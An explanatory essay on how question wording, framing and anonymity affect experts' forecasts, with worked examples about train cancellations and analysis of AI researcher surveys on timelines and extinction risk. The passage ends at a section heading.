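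Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tried this in three studies with a total of 79 experts, who estimated rates of infectious disease or numbers of marine invertebrates. The experts were still overconfident by about 12 percentage points on average, with ranges given at 80% confidence containing the true value 68% of the time, but this was much less overconfidence than earlier research had found. In the two studies that allowed a comparison, adding the fourth question seemed to reduce overconfidence moderately (by 0.61 standard deviations) compared with the usual procedure. But the samples were small, and the true effect could plausibly be between almost nothing and twice that size.

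*Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) tested whether thinking about the extremes first improves the best guess, as many users of the method also believe. In three experiments with 550 members of the public, some participants gave their best estimate before the range and others gave it afterwards. The order made a significant difference in only one of nine comparisons, and it didn't affect how well people's confidence matched their results. An interviewer therefore probably loses little by asking for the best guess first. These results don't weaken the case for the fourth question, because all the participants rated their own confidence.

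### When a precise question goes wrong

Interviewers tend to ask about whatever somebody already counts, and may miss what they cared about. For example, a train company could cancel only 2% of its trains in 2028 but run all the others an hour late. A spokesperson who had given a low probability of frequent cancellations would have been right, but anyone who relied on that forecast to plan a commute would have been badly misled.

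A precise question can also produce a number that has little evidence to support it. Kent complained that his superiors wouldn't accept "it is impossible to estimate" as an answer and threatened to take their questions to people who knew less. A spokesperson under similar pressure might say 40% just to end the conversation. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* makes the more basic objection that an expert's knowledge needn't correspond to any single probability. EFSA's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* allows experts to give upper and lower bounds on a probability. The spokesperson could answer "between 10% and 40%", or say that she doesn't know, without inventing a figure.

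Precise wording also gives people loopholes. If the regulator counts a train as cancelled only when it was still in the timetable the night before, the company could drop hundreds of trains each evening and stay under 5%. A spokesperson who knew this could truthfully give a low probability while expecting serious disruption for passengers. It helps to ask somebody who knows the industry how they would evade the question. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* treats repeated testing of questions as one of the main issues in expert elicitation.

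Asking several linked questions reduces all these problems. The interviewer could ask about cancellations, late trains and the number of trains in the timetable, to catch a company that improves one figure by worsening another. She could also ask what kind of disruption the figures would miss.

Linked questions can also put numbers on a forecast that depends on an "if". When Kent's colleagues had to estimate something they couldn't, they would write that it would probably happen "but only if" various other things did, without saying how likely those things were. Suppose the spokesperson says that everything depends on whether the drivers strike. The interviewer can ask for the probability of a strike (30%, say), the probability of reaching 5% cancellations if there is one (80%), and the probability if there isn't (10%). Together these imply 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, or 31%. If she had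 earlier put the chance of reaching 5% at 10%, at least one of her numbers must be wrong. She may have deliberately understated her earlier figure, or she may never have worked it through, and the interviewer can ask which number she would change.

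## What a blunt question tells the respondent about the asker

Two interviewers could ask the train company's spokesperson about cancellations in 2028 and get different answers. One asks, "You won't be cancelling more trains in 2028, will you?" and sounds as if he hopes to hear no. The other asks, "How many more trains will you be cancelling in 2028?" and sounds as if she has heard about a shortage of drivers and will object if the answer is a slogan.

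Minson, VanEpps and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth*, proposed that people treat a question as a clue about the person asking it. Respondents use it to judge whether she knows enough to spot a false answer and whether she would challenge a weak one. The better informed and more persistent she seems, the more honestly they answer.

The researchers compared three kinds of question, which they illustrated with a project that might overspend:

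- "How is the project going?" is a general question. It mentions no problem, so the asker seems to know little and the respondent can talk about anything.
- "The project is not likely to run over budget, is it?" is a positive assumption question, because it takes the absence of a problem for granted. The asker evidently knows that budgets can go wrong, but seems to want to avoid an argument.
- "How much over budget is this project likely to run?" is a negative assumption question, because it takes the problem for granted. The asker seems informed and ready for an awkward answer.

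### What people admitted

In the first experiment, 900 Americans imagined an interview for an internship at the US Department of Energy. Each typed an answer to one question about their real habits at work. The question was about fake sick days, gossip about a colleague, or personal email and social media during working hours. In the second, 101 people at an American business school each played a hiring manager and met face to face with a job candidate who was secretly working for the researchers. The managers expected an extra dollar if the candidate took the job. Their briefing described a firm that had settled a lawsuit over its treatment of junior staff and logged 162 official complaints since.

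In the third experiment, people sold a used iPod over online chat for a share of the price. It had frozen twice and lost all its music. The "buyer", in fact a script, asked "What can you tell me about it?", "It doesn't have any problems, does it?" or "What problems does it have?" The fourth returned to the imaginary job interview, with 500 people, and compared a common way of wasting time at work (personal email and social media) with a rare one (online gaming). One group answered a general question that served for both. These are the shares who admitted the problem:

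| Experiment | General | Positive assumption | Negative assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own habits at work (900 people) | 0% | 19% | 28% |
| Complaints at the firm (101 people) | 12% | 39% | 100% |
| Faulty iPod (219 people, after exclusions) | 8% | 61% | 89% |
| Email and social media at work (500 people, shared with the next row) | 1% | 7% | 30% |
| Gaming at work | 1% | 1% | 2% |

The low figures for general questions are weaker evidence of dishonesty than they seem, because someone invited to describe her attendance at work hasn't lied if she leaves out a fake sick day. But respondents can easily talk about something else instead. When the candidate asked about the firm's culture, the hiring managers mentioned the new system for tracking complaints, the free coffee and "Casual Jeans Fridays". They rated their own honesty about as highly as the managers who had admitted the complaints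 did. An expert who gives a guarded answer to a general question may also feel that she has been perfectly frank.

The researchers counted any acknowledgement of complaints since the lawsuit as candid, so the 100% would include a manager who said "a few". The question got every manager to acknowledge complaints, but we can't tell from this figure how many came near the true number, which matters a lot to somebody asking for a forecast.

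### Does the explanation hold up?

Minson and colleagues used the iPod sale to test their explanation. Sellers did think that a buyer who mentioned problems knew more, and that a buyer who took problems for granted was more assertive. Independent raters scored the sellers' honesty from 1 to 5. Replies to the two questions that mentioned problems scored 0.88 points higher than replies to the general question, and the buyer's apparent knowledge statistically accounted for 0.38 of those points. Replies to the negative assumption question scored 0.92 points higher than replies to the other two, but the buyer's apparent assertiveness accounted for only 0.11 of those points. So there is better evidence that people respond to how much the asker seems to know than that they respond to whether she seems likely to press on.

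Even the first result is uncertain, because the sellers rated the buyer after they had replied. One item asked whether the buyer was aware that the iPod might have a problem. A seller who had just told the buyer about the crashes would naturally say yes, whatever his reason for telling.

Another, simpler explanation for much of the pattern is that "What problems does it have?" asks for the problems, unlike "What can you tell me about it?" Separating the two explanations would require testing a neutral question about the same issue, such as "Has it ever had any problems?", and Minson and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test one. This is a serious gap for forecasting, because "What is the probability that the project will run over budget?" is a neutral question. The experiments show that naming the problem helps and that phrasing the question hopefully is a mistake, but they don't show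 that presuming the worst works better than asking neutrally.

### When asking directly backfires

A direct question can also prompt someone to lie who would otherwise have stayed silent. *Curtailing Deception* (Schweitzer and Croson, 1999) reports two negotiation studies. In the first, with 80 people, direct questions reduced deception overall. In the second, with 74 pairs, they were especially effective at preventing lies of omission (keeping quiet about a problem) but may have increased lies of commission (saying something false).

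This makes sense because the comparison was with asking nothing. A negotiator can hide a fault without lying if nobody asks about it. Once somebody does, he has to admit it, dodge or lie. An interviewer may still prefer to ask, since she can later quote a false denial back to the company. But if she believes the denial, she is worse off than if she had never asked. Asking also makes dodging more conspicuous. Warwick Business School advises managers that evasion is easier to detect when everyone clearly expects a direct answer.

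*Strangers on a Plane* (John, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2011) found that asking outright can reduce admissions. In the study, 890 visitors to a *New York Times* science blog took a survey called "Test Your Ethics". Some answered yes or no when asked whether they had done various things. Others rated how unethical each thing was, using one scale if they had done it and another if they hadn't. On nine intrusive topics, an average of 19% admitted to the behaviour when asked outright, compared with 24% when they revealed it by their choice of scale. For cheating on a tax return, the figures were 13% and 22%. On less intrusive topics, such as littering, the method made no significant difference.

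Some of the extra admissions may be slips, since a hurried reader could easily confuse two nearly identical scales. If most are real, though, they contradict the other experiments less than they seem to. The outright question made no assumption about the answer, and no interviewer was there to follow it up. The indirect version included a scale for people who had done the thing, as if doing it were nothing unusual. A negative assumption question may work partly in the same way. Someone who hears "How much over budget?" may conclude that projects usually run over and that she can safely say so.

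Plain questions can fail badly when the stakes are high. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) collects studies that compared people's answers with records about them. In a study of business taxes in Uganda, 85% of those who had evaded tax did not admit it.

### Forgiving wording

Survey researchers sometimes tell respondents that a failing is common to encourage them to admit to it. This is called forgiving wording, and it often has no effect. In an experiment reported in *How to survey about electoral turnout*, some respondents first read that people may miss an election because they are ill or busy, or because they don't want to vote. Of these, 87.0% said they had voted, compared with 87.9% of those who read no introduction, a difference that could easily be chance. *The impact of "forgiving" introductions on the reporting of sensitive behavior* (2011)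 describes an experiment that asked 3,802 people about their use of sexual media content. The forgiving introduction made no overall difference, and increased admissions only among people aged 12 to 25 who tended to give answers that made them look good.

Forgiving answer options seem to encourage candour more than forgiving introductions do. Daoust, Bélanger and colleagues (2021), in *A guilt-free strategy increases self-reported non-compliance with COVID-19 preventive measures*, surveyed people in 12 countries. They asked half of them outright whether they had done things like meeting people without keeping a distance. The other half read a forgiving introduction and could answer "occasionally" or "only when necessary" as well as yes or no. The forgiving version raised admissions by 9 to 16 percentage points, depending on the behaviour. In an earlier Canadian experiment, reported in *How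 to Survey Citizens' Compliance with COVID-19 Public Health Measures*, the introduction alone had added only two or three points. Zaal, Hoeks and Ongena (2025), in *No Introduction Necessary*, tested the two parts separately on a Dutch sample of 1,151. The forgiving answer options reduced bias in the answers by up to 23%, while the introduction had no detectable effect.

The forgiving version may draw more confessions partly because three of its four boxes count as confessions, so people who tick boxes at random will confess more often. Daoust and colleagues checked this in Canada. The forgiving version added about 10 points for behaviour that the government had told people to avoid, but only about 3 for risky behaviour that the government hadn't warned against. The extra boxes therefore probably explain some of the effect but not most of it.

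An interviewer probably gains little, then, by telling the train company's spokesperson that every operator has bad years. She might gain more by accepting a softened answer such as "only if the drivers strike" and then asking how likely a strike is. Even this has limits, because a spokesperson is more likely to be worried about her job than her conscience. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest forgiving wording for people who don't want to think badly of themselves, and strong anonymity for people who fear punishment.

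### What the asker risks

Interviewers may also avoid blunt questions for fear of giving offence. In the fourth of Minson and colleagues' experiments, people rated an imaginary interviewer's warmth and competence. An interviewer who asked the general question scored 4.85. One who assumed that the respondent used work time for email or social media scored 4.30, and one who assumed online gaming scored 3.77. Even the interviewer who asked politely, "you don't use work time for online gaming, right?", scored only 4.04. So an interviewer who asks bluntly about an unlikely failing loses goodwill and, judging by the 2% who admitted to gaming, gains almost nothing. However, the hiring managers, who had real complaints to hide, thought no worse of the candidate who asked how many complaints there were.

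Most people expect sensitive questions to cause far more offence than they do. *The (better than expected) consequences of asking sensitive questions* (Hart, VanEpps and Schweitzer, 2021) reports five experiments with 1,427 people. Those who asked a conversation partner questions like "How much is your salary?" made about as good an impression as those who asked how the partner got to work, although they had expected to make a worse one. This was true of friends and strangers, online and face to face. The researchers told Knowledge at Wharton that people chose even fewer sensitive questions when they could earn a bonus for making a good impression.

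These results fit together if people mind an unfounded accusation more than a personal question, such as one about their salary. Kessler (2023), in *Questions and deception*, an article on Hart's research, offers another reason why sensitive questions may not upset people, which is that they can often withhold the answer or lie. A spokesperson facing three follow-ups doesn't have that option. She can also refuse the next interview, whereas a participant in an experiment has no similar leverage over the person asking. A reporter who needs access to the company next month therefore has more to lose than these experiments suggest, though probably still less than he fears.

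### Does this work for forecasts?

None of the experiments tested a question that asks for a forecast, such as "How much over budget is this project likely to run?" The hiring managers knew about the complaints and the sellers knew about the crashes. If they were honest because the asker seemed likely to catch a lie, the effect may be much weaker for forecasts, since nobody can catch a false forecast when it is given. Minson and colleagues cite an experiment by Hanmer, Banks and White in which more people admitted that they hadn't voted when they thought the researchers would check. An interviewer can't check a forecast about 2028 in that way. Even if the event happens, a spokesperson who said 10% but believed 40% can still say that the unlikely outcome occurred.

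But a forecast usually depends on facts that somebody could check now. The interviewer can ask how many drivers the company is short of, how many trains it cancelled last month, and how many cancellations its budget assumes. The spokesperson knows these things or can find them out, and the interviewer may already have heard them from somebody else. These questions are much closer to the ones in the experiments, so bluntness is more likely to work. Once she has admitted that the company is short of 200 drivers, she will find it harder to say that the chance of widespread cancellations is only 2%.

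The larger danger is that the question will suggest an answer. Minson and colleagues describe studies in which Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues asked people about films they had just watched. People asked about cars that had "smashed" into each other estimated higher speeds than people asked about cars that had "bumped". In another study, the researchers asked some viewers how fast a car was going when it passed a barn that wasn't in the film. A week later, those viewers were more likely than the others to remember a barn.

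Minson and colleagues suggest that the people who heard "smashed" may have assumed that the experimenter, who had seen the film, thought the cars were going fast. If so, an interviewer who seems to know that cancellations will rise can affect two experts in opposite ways. An expert who privately believes it and was going to deny it may now admit it. An expert who has no firm view may adopt the interviewer's, and the two answers will sound alike. The experiments with the managers and the iPod couldn't reveal this problem, because everybody in them had something to admit. It is reassuring that hardly anybody falsely confessed to gaming at work, but people know whether they play games at work much better than they know what will happen in 2028.

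A blunt question may also affect the outcome when the forecaster has some control over it. Minson and colleagues warn that a manager who has been fighting to keep a project within budget might take the question "How much over?" as permission to spend more.

Kessler reports Hart's advice to ask neutral questions that don't reveal the asker's assumptions. This agrees with the research on accountability, which found that people shift towards an audience's view when they know it. But an interviewer can safely assume what nobody disputes. One of Kessler's examples of a good question, "How long will it be until I have to change this car's tires?", assumes that the tyres will wear out, as all tyres do. Similarly, "What share of your trains will you cancel in 2028?" assumes that the company will cancel some, as every train company does, and the spokesperson can still name a low figure. "How much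 worse will cancellations get?" assumes that they will get worse, which is what the interviewer is trying to find out.

### Three ways to ask about the same trains

The interviewer still wants to know how likely the company is to cancel at least 5% of its trains in 2028.

The interviewer could presume the worst and ask, **"How far above 5% will your cancellations go in 2028?"** A spokesperson who has seen an alarming internal forecast may decide that the interviewer has seen it too, and stop pretending. But the question doesn't ask for a probability, and a spokesperson who expects 4% has to reject its premise, which is also what one with something to hide will do. If the spokesperson does name a figure, it may be one that the interviewer supplied.

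The interviewer could ask neutrally but show what she knows: "You cancelled 3% of your trains last year, and you are 200 drivers short. What is the probability that you will cancel at least 5% in 2028?" The spokesperson can give any answer from 0% to 100%, but the two facts bias the question if she leaves out that the company has just hired 150 trainees. A spokesperson determined to give the official position can also still say "very low, perhaps 5%" without much discomfort.

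Or the interviewer could ask for both sides: **"What is the strongest case that you will cancel at least 5% of your trains in 2028, and what is the strongest case that you won't? Having considered both, what probability would you give?"** The spokesperson can describe the driver shortage without seeming to predict a disaster, because she has been asked to argue that side. If she has thought about the risk, she will probably have details to offer. Otherwise, she may discover that she has no basis for a number. The wording doesn't favour either answer. However, a practised spokesperson can recite both cases and then decline to choose, and giving the two sides equal time may draw an unsure one towards 50%, even if the evidence strongly favours one side. None of these experiments tested the balanced form, so its advantages are plausible but unproven.

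If there is time for more than one version, the interviewer should ask the neutral one first, since nobody can give an independent estimate after hearing "how far above 5%". The interviewer can then ask the balanced version and, if the spokesperson changes her number, ask which argument changed her mind.

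## How the form of a question moves the answer

Even a neutral question can be asked in more than one form. The interviewer could ask the train company's spokesperson how likely the company is to have a year with 5% cancellations by 2035, or by which year the chance of this will reach 50%. Both questions are specific, and if the spokesperson has a settled belief, the two answers will agree. If they don't, the difference is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by the wording or format of a question whose substance is the same.

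This effect is hard to measure in one person, because she will remember her first answer when she hears the second question. A survey can give each version of the question to a random group and compare their answers. The research group AI Impacts does this in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, offered them $50 each, and received 2,778 responses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version of the results.

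### Asking for a probability or for a year

One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which the survey defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the people who got this question estimated the chance of it within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half estimated how many years would pass before the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers:

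| Chance of it happening... | Median answer | Years until the chance is... | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| within 10 years | 10% | 10% | 5 years |
| within 20 years | 30% | 50% | 20 years |
| within 40 years | 50% | 90% | 50 years |

The typical person in the first group therefore gave a 30% chance for the next 20 years, while the typical person in the second group gave 50%. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The first group's average reached 50% after 34 years, and the second group's after 17. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had also produced later dates when the question fixed the years.

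Grace and colleagues don't say why this happens. One possible reason is that "How many years until there is a 90% chance?" presupposes that the chance will get that high, much as "How much over budget?" presupposes an overrun. People who doubt it can express that only by giving an enormous number, and a few evidently did, because the mean answer to that question was about 457,000 years. With the other form, doubters can answer "5%" for each of the three dates, 10, 20 and 40 years away. Those dates might also suggest to someone without a firm view that the event is decades away.

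In the 2024 preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote that they didn't know which form was more accurate, and they gave the two equal weight.

Framing effects distort comparisons over time less than they distort single estimates. Even the longer of the two 2023 estimates, 34 years, was shorter than the combined estimate from both forms in 2022, which was 37 years. Researchers clearly expected a shorter wait than they had in 2022, although the survey left the length of that wait quite unclear.

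### All tasks or all occupations

Other respondents were asked about "full automation of labour", which the survey defined as the point when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job, so full automation shouldn't come later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet the 1,714 people who answered about tasks gave a 50% chance by 2047, while the 774 who answered about occupations gave a 50% chance by 2116. The equivalent gap was 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

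Grace and colleagues admit that they don't know the reason, but they and the preprint suggest several:

- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". The others may have allowed for wars or bans.
- Before answering about all occupations, people forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about specific jobs may have changed their expectations.
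- People may have thought of occupations as involving physical work and of tasks as not involving it.
- They may have imagined employers actually replacing workers, although the question told them to consider only whether it was feasible.

The first explanation probably can't account for the whole gap. By Adamczewski's figures, the forecast for tasks reached 50% in 2047, but the forecast for occupations had reached only 20% by 2051. For disruption alone to cut 50% to 20%, respondents would have to see about a 60% chance of a disruption serious enough to stop automation by then. That seems high for a group that mostly expected faster progress than a year earlier. The second explanation looks more promising, because anyone who has just named the hardest job to automate is likely to remember that "all" includes it.

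A future survey could test this by asking half of the group about all occupations first.

The researchers also estimated when machines would match people in a third way. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, then assumed that progress would continue at the same rate. The median estimate was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 years for all occupations. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because a single area of AI is much narrower than "every task".

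Articles that report a date from the survey mostly give only one of the two. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the preprint and found seven that reported a date for tasks or occupations. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. He prefers to pool the two questions, which puts the 50% point at 2073 by his method. Pooling makes it harder to pick the date one likes, but hardly anyone who answered either question would recognise 2073 as their own forecast.

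### Four questions about extinction

Nearly everyone in the survey answered two questions about the worst outcomes of AI. In one, they divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other came in three versions, and each person got one at random. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wording and the averages, and the journal version adds how many people answered 10% or more:

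| Question | People | Median | Mean | Answered at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 100% given to "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

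The last question had the highest median and mean of the three versions. It should have had the lowest, or at most equalled the general one, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Perhaps people found the danger easier to imagine once the question described it.

The doubled median makes this effect look bigger than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them say 10% or more. In the general version 47% of respondents did, and in the version about control 51% did.

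Newspapers simplified the wording further. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, they ran variations of the same headline in January 2024, that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. But three of the four questions also covered "disempowerment", and the fourth gave extinction only as an example. Katja Grace, who led the survey, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and that some respondents wrote in other catastrophes.

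### How the answer boxes change a probability

People who divide 100% among several boxes tend towards equal shares, especially if they have no firm view, so their answers depend on how the form divides the possibilities. Psychologists call this a partition effect. In the related unpacking effect, people usually give an event a higher total probability when the question splits it into named parts.

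Suppose the train company's spokesperson believes that there is a 20% chance of at least 5% cancellations in 2028. Suppose also that her answer is a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on this belief and 40% on an even split between the boxes. (The weights are invented, and a person with firm views would put less on the even split.)

- With two boxes, "under 5%" and "5% or more", an even split would put 50% in the upper box. She answers 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 50% = 32%.
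- If the form splits the upper box into "5% to 7%", "7% to 10%" and "over 10%", three of the four boxes count as 5% or more. She answers 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 75% = 42%.
- If the form splits the lower box into three instead, only one of four boxes counts. She answers 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 25% = 22%.

The spokesperson's belief is the same each time. The second form adds an unpacking effect because it breaks the event into parts. Unpacking can also improve a forecast. If the form lists strikes, storms and driver shortages, she may realize she had forgotten storms and raise her estimate for a good reason.

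The extinction questions fit this pattern. The natural default is 20% for each of five boxes but 50% for a single probability, and the five-box question had the lower mean (9% against 16.2%). Its mean was lower even though respondents were told to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which should have raised the number. But the two questions also described the bad outcome differently, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the boxes.

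### "How likely?" and "What worries you most?"

In the summer of 2024, researchers at University College London surveyed people who had written AI papers, and analysed 4,260 responses. They rejected the idea of asking for probabilities and instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", letting people answer in their own words. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3.4% of the replies mentioned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for other misuse, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for the impact on jobs.

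The two surveys can both be right about what researchers think. A researcher can sincerely say that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and that misinformation worries her most. She may regard misinformation as certain, already harmful and closer to her own work. If every AI researcher thought like this, the median estimate of the chance of extinction would be 5% and nobody would name extinction as their main worry.

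The 2023 survey itself contains evidence for this reading. In it, 1,345 people rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. False information ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked lower, although more than 30% chose one of those two levels for every scenario. People could express concern about several scenarios, whereas the London survey allowed only one.

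The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the London team sorted the replies. The team used 51 categories, with separate ones for alignment and control (4.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk would give up to 10%, about as common as malicious use, or somewhat less if some replies fell into more than one category. But a fair comparison would also merge other related categories, and the four about how people use AI cover nearly 25% of replies in total.

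O’Donovan and colleagues argue that the 2023 survey treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that its focus on probabilities hid their diversity and uncertainty. They also note that an organisation concerned with existential risk ran it. The warning about privileged knowledge is fair, and Grace and colleagues write that researchers are experts in AI rather than in forecasting. The criticism about hidden diversity and uncertainty is less convincing, because the survey reported very wide disagreement on almost every question.

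In its FAQ, AI Impacts replies that the London survey had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for its own, reported no efforts to reduce or measure the bias this might cause, and discarded 20% of completed surveys. The London team gives its response rate as 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, whereas the 4% counts only the responses the team analysed. The team kept only responses from people who had finished the survey and ticked a consent box, which presumably explains the discarded ones. A low response rate is still a weakness, and the team accepts that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

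AI Impacts checked whether worried respondents had inflated its results. Among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability for extinction or a similar outcome was also 5%. This makes it unlikely that worried respondents produced the figure. But a question's wording can most easily change the answers of people who have hardly thought about it.

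### Percentages or odds

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, found a much larger effect when it changed the scale on which people answered. In 2022 it ran a tournament on threats to humanity for experts and superforecasters, described in its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Alongside the tournament, it surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public, mostly from the UK and the US, according to Williams and the institute. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

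In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, including getting tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in X in "1 in X". The median for extinction by 2100 was now 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than the earlier 5% and lower than the probability given for a newborn becoming president. The median for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than the earlier 2%.

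The institute changed the scale and added examples at the same time, so either could be responsible. In the discussion below the announcement, one commenter argued that percentages make people think of numbers from 1 to 99, while people mostly see odds such as "1 in a million" used for lotteries and other rare events. Another thought the rare examples probably mattered more. He suggested separating the two explanations by showing some people the rare events as percentages and others common events as odds, such as rolling a five on a die (1 in 6).

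An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected a smaller effect among the people in the tournament, because most of the experts had already thought about the risks, so the question would influence their answers less, and because superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. A commenter agreed but said the effect could be a thousand times smaller and still change the experts' answers enormously.

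This matters for the AI researchers' 5%. Grace argues in the FAQ that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1% and have no reason to write 5%. She adds that respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than those who hadn't. The percentage scale doesn't stop everyone from giving probabilities below 1%, since the superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI was 0.38%. However, the respondents who had thought a lot about the subject also answered in percentages, so we can't tell from their answers what they would have said in odds. Even if odds did produce much lower numbers, those numbers wouldn't necessarily be closer to what people believed. Many members of the public probably had no belief precise enough to distinguish 1 in 20 from 1 in 15 million, and let the form of the question guide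 their answer.

### A forecast of what the panel will say

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported the first results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it surveys repeatedly. One question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would, at that time, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. *Introducing LEAP* reported the answers as the average expert's probabilities for the scenarios themselves, with a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

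A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. If a pollster predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may well be 90%.

Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The average share she expects is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%, and the most likely share is 10%. Asked what share of the panel will choose "rapid", she could sensibly give either number, and neither is her 20%. Another panellist might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 26% of the panel to choose "rapid". He would answer 26%, as she might, despite holding a quite different belief.

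One of the report's authors defended the question because a panel's eventual verdict gives the institute something to score when a matter has no official statistic. At first he also defended calling the answers probabilities, though he agreed that the report should have said "best matching". By 2 December the institute had kept the number but changed the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. If the report's writers could confuse the two meanings, some panellists probably did too, and changing the report can't correct their answers.

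The post also criticised the scenarios. Even the slow one had AI doing about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots loading dishwashers in some homes. Panellists who expected less had no lower option, and the label "slow" might persuade unsure ones that this much progress was the minimum. The author replied that "best matching" covered slower progress, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. The institute would have to give part of the panel a different set of scenarios to find out whether the originals influenced the answers.

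### Using more than one form

The best remedy available is to write several reasonable versions of a question and assign them to respondents at random. If the answers agree, as they did when AI Impacts gave half its respondents an extra example of AI safety research, the wording probably has little effect on the result. If they disagree, the researcher can report the range. For high-level machine intelligence, "17 to 34 years, depending on the question" is more informative than the single date of 2047. Averaging the answers across versions is convenient, but there's no reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

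Researchers should also publish the exact wording of each question and whatever people read just before it. Without that text, nobody could have noticed that AI Impacts told only one of its groups to assume that science would continue undisrupted, or that the panel had predicted votes.

Survey reports should also show how much individuals disagree. Adamczewski's pooled results give a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, but the middle half of respondents ranged from 1% to 60%. He also found that forecasts for automating all occupations by 2080 or 2100 clustered near 0% and near 100%, so an average of about 50% would describe almost nobody. Some of this spread comes from the different forms of the question rather than from disagreement between people.

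An interviewer with only one expert can't randomise the form of the question, but she can ask early in the conversation how likely the event is within 20 years, and much later ask by what year it is 50% likely. If the expert says 30% and then "in about 20 years", she can point out the mismatch and ask which answer the expert would keep. An interviewer with a dozen experts can toss a coin before each conversation to decide which form to ask first.

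Even a well-designed survey detects only the framing effects its designers thought to test. AI Impacts varied the years, the probabilities, the tasks and the description of the catastrophe, but all its respondents gave their probabilities of extinction as percentages, so the survey could not show whether a different answer format would have changed them.

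## Anonymity, confidentiality and masked answers

Rewording a question does little to help an expert who is afraid to answer. The train company's spokesperson may privately think there is a 40% chance of widespread cancellations in 2028, but know that her employer would sack her for saying so in a newspaper. An interviewer can offer her anonymity, but that can mean several things.

| What the interviewer promises | Who can still link the answer to her | What it protects her against |
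|---|---|---|
| To quote her by name | Everybody | Nothing, though she gets the credit if she is right |
| To quote her by role, as "a train company manager" | Colleagues who recognise her opinions or phrasing | Strangers, and anyone who later searches for her name |
| To use her remarks without attribution (the Chatham House Rule) | Everybody in the room | Readers and employers outside the room, as long as nobody talks |
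| To keep her identity confidential | The researcher, and anyone who gets hold of the researcher's files | Readers, colleagues and her employer |
| To collect her answer without learning who she is | Nobody, unless the answer itself gives her away | All of these people, and the researcher too |

The Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute that wrote it, lets participants use whatever they hear at a meeting but forbids them to reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or anyone else there. A journalist who attributes a remark to "somebody from the train company" breaks the Rule by revealing the speaker's affiliation. When the Rule isn't strict enough, the institute may hold an event off the record.

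The promise a spokesperson needs depends on who she is afraid will identify her. Quoting her by role keeps her name out of search results, but it won't hide her from her boss if only three people have seen the company's cancellation forecasts. An anonymous online form won't hide her from her boss either if she enters the exact figure from one of those forecasts. An interviewer should probably ask who she is worried about before promising anything.

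### The Federal Reserve transcripts

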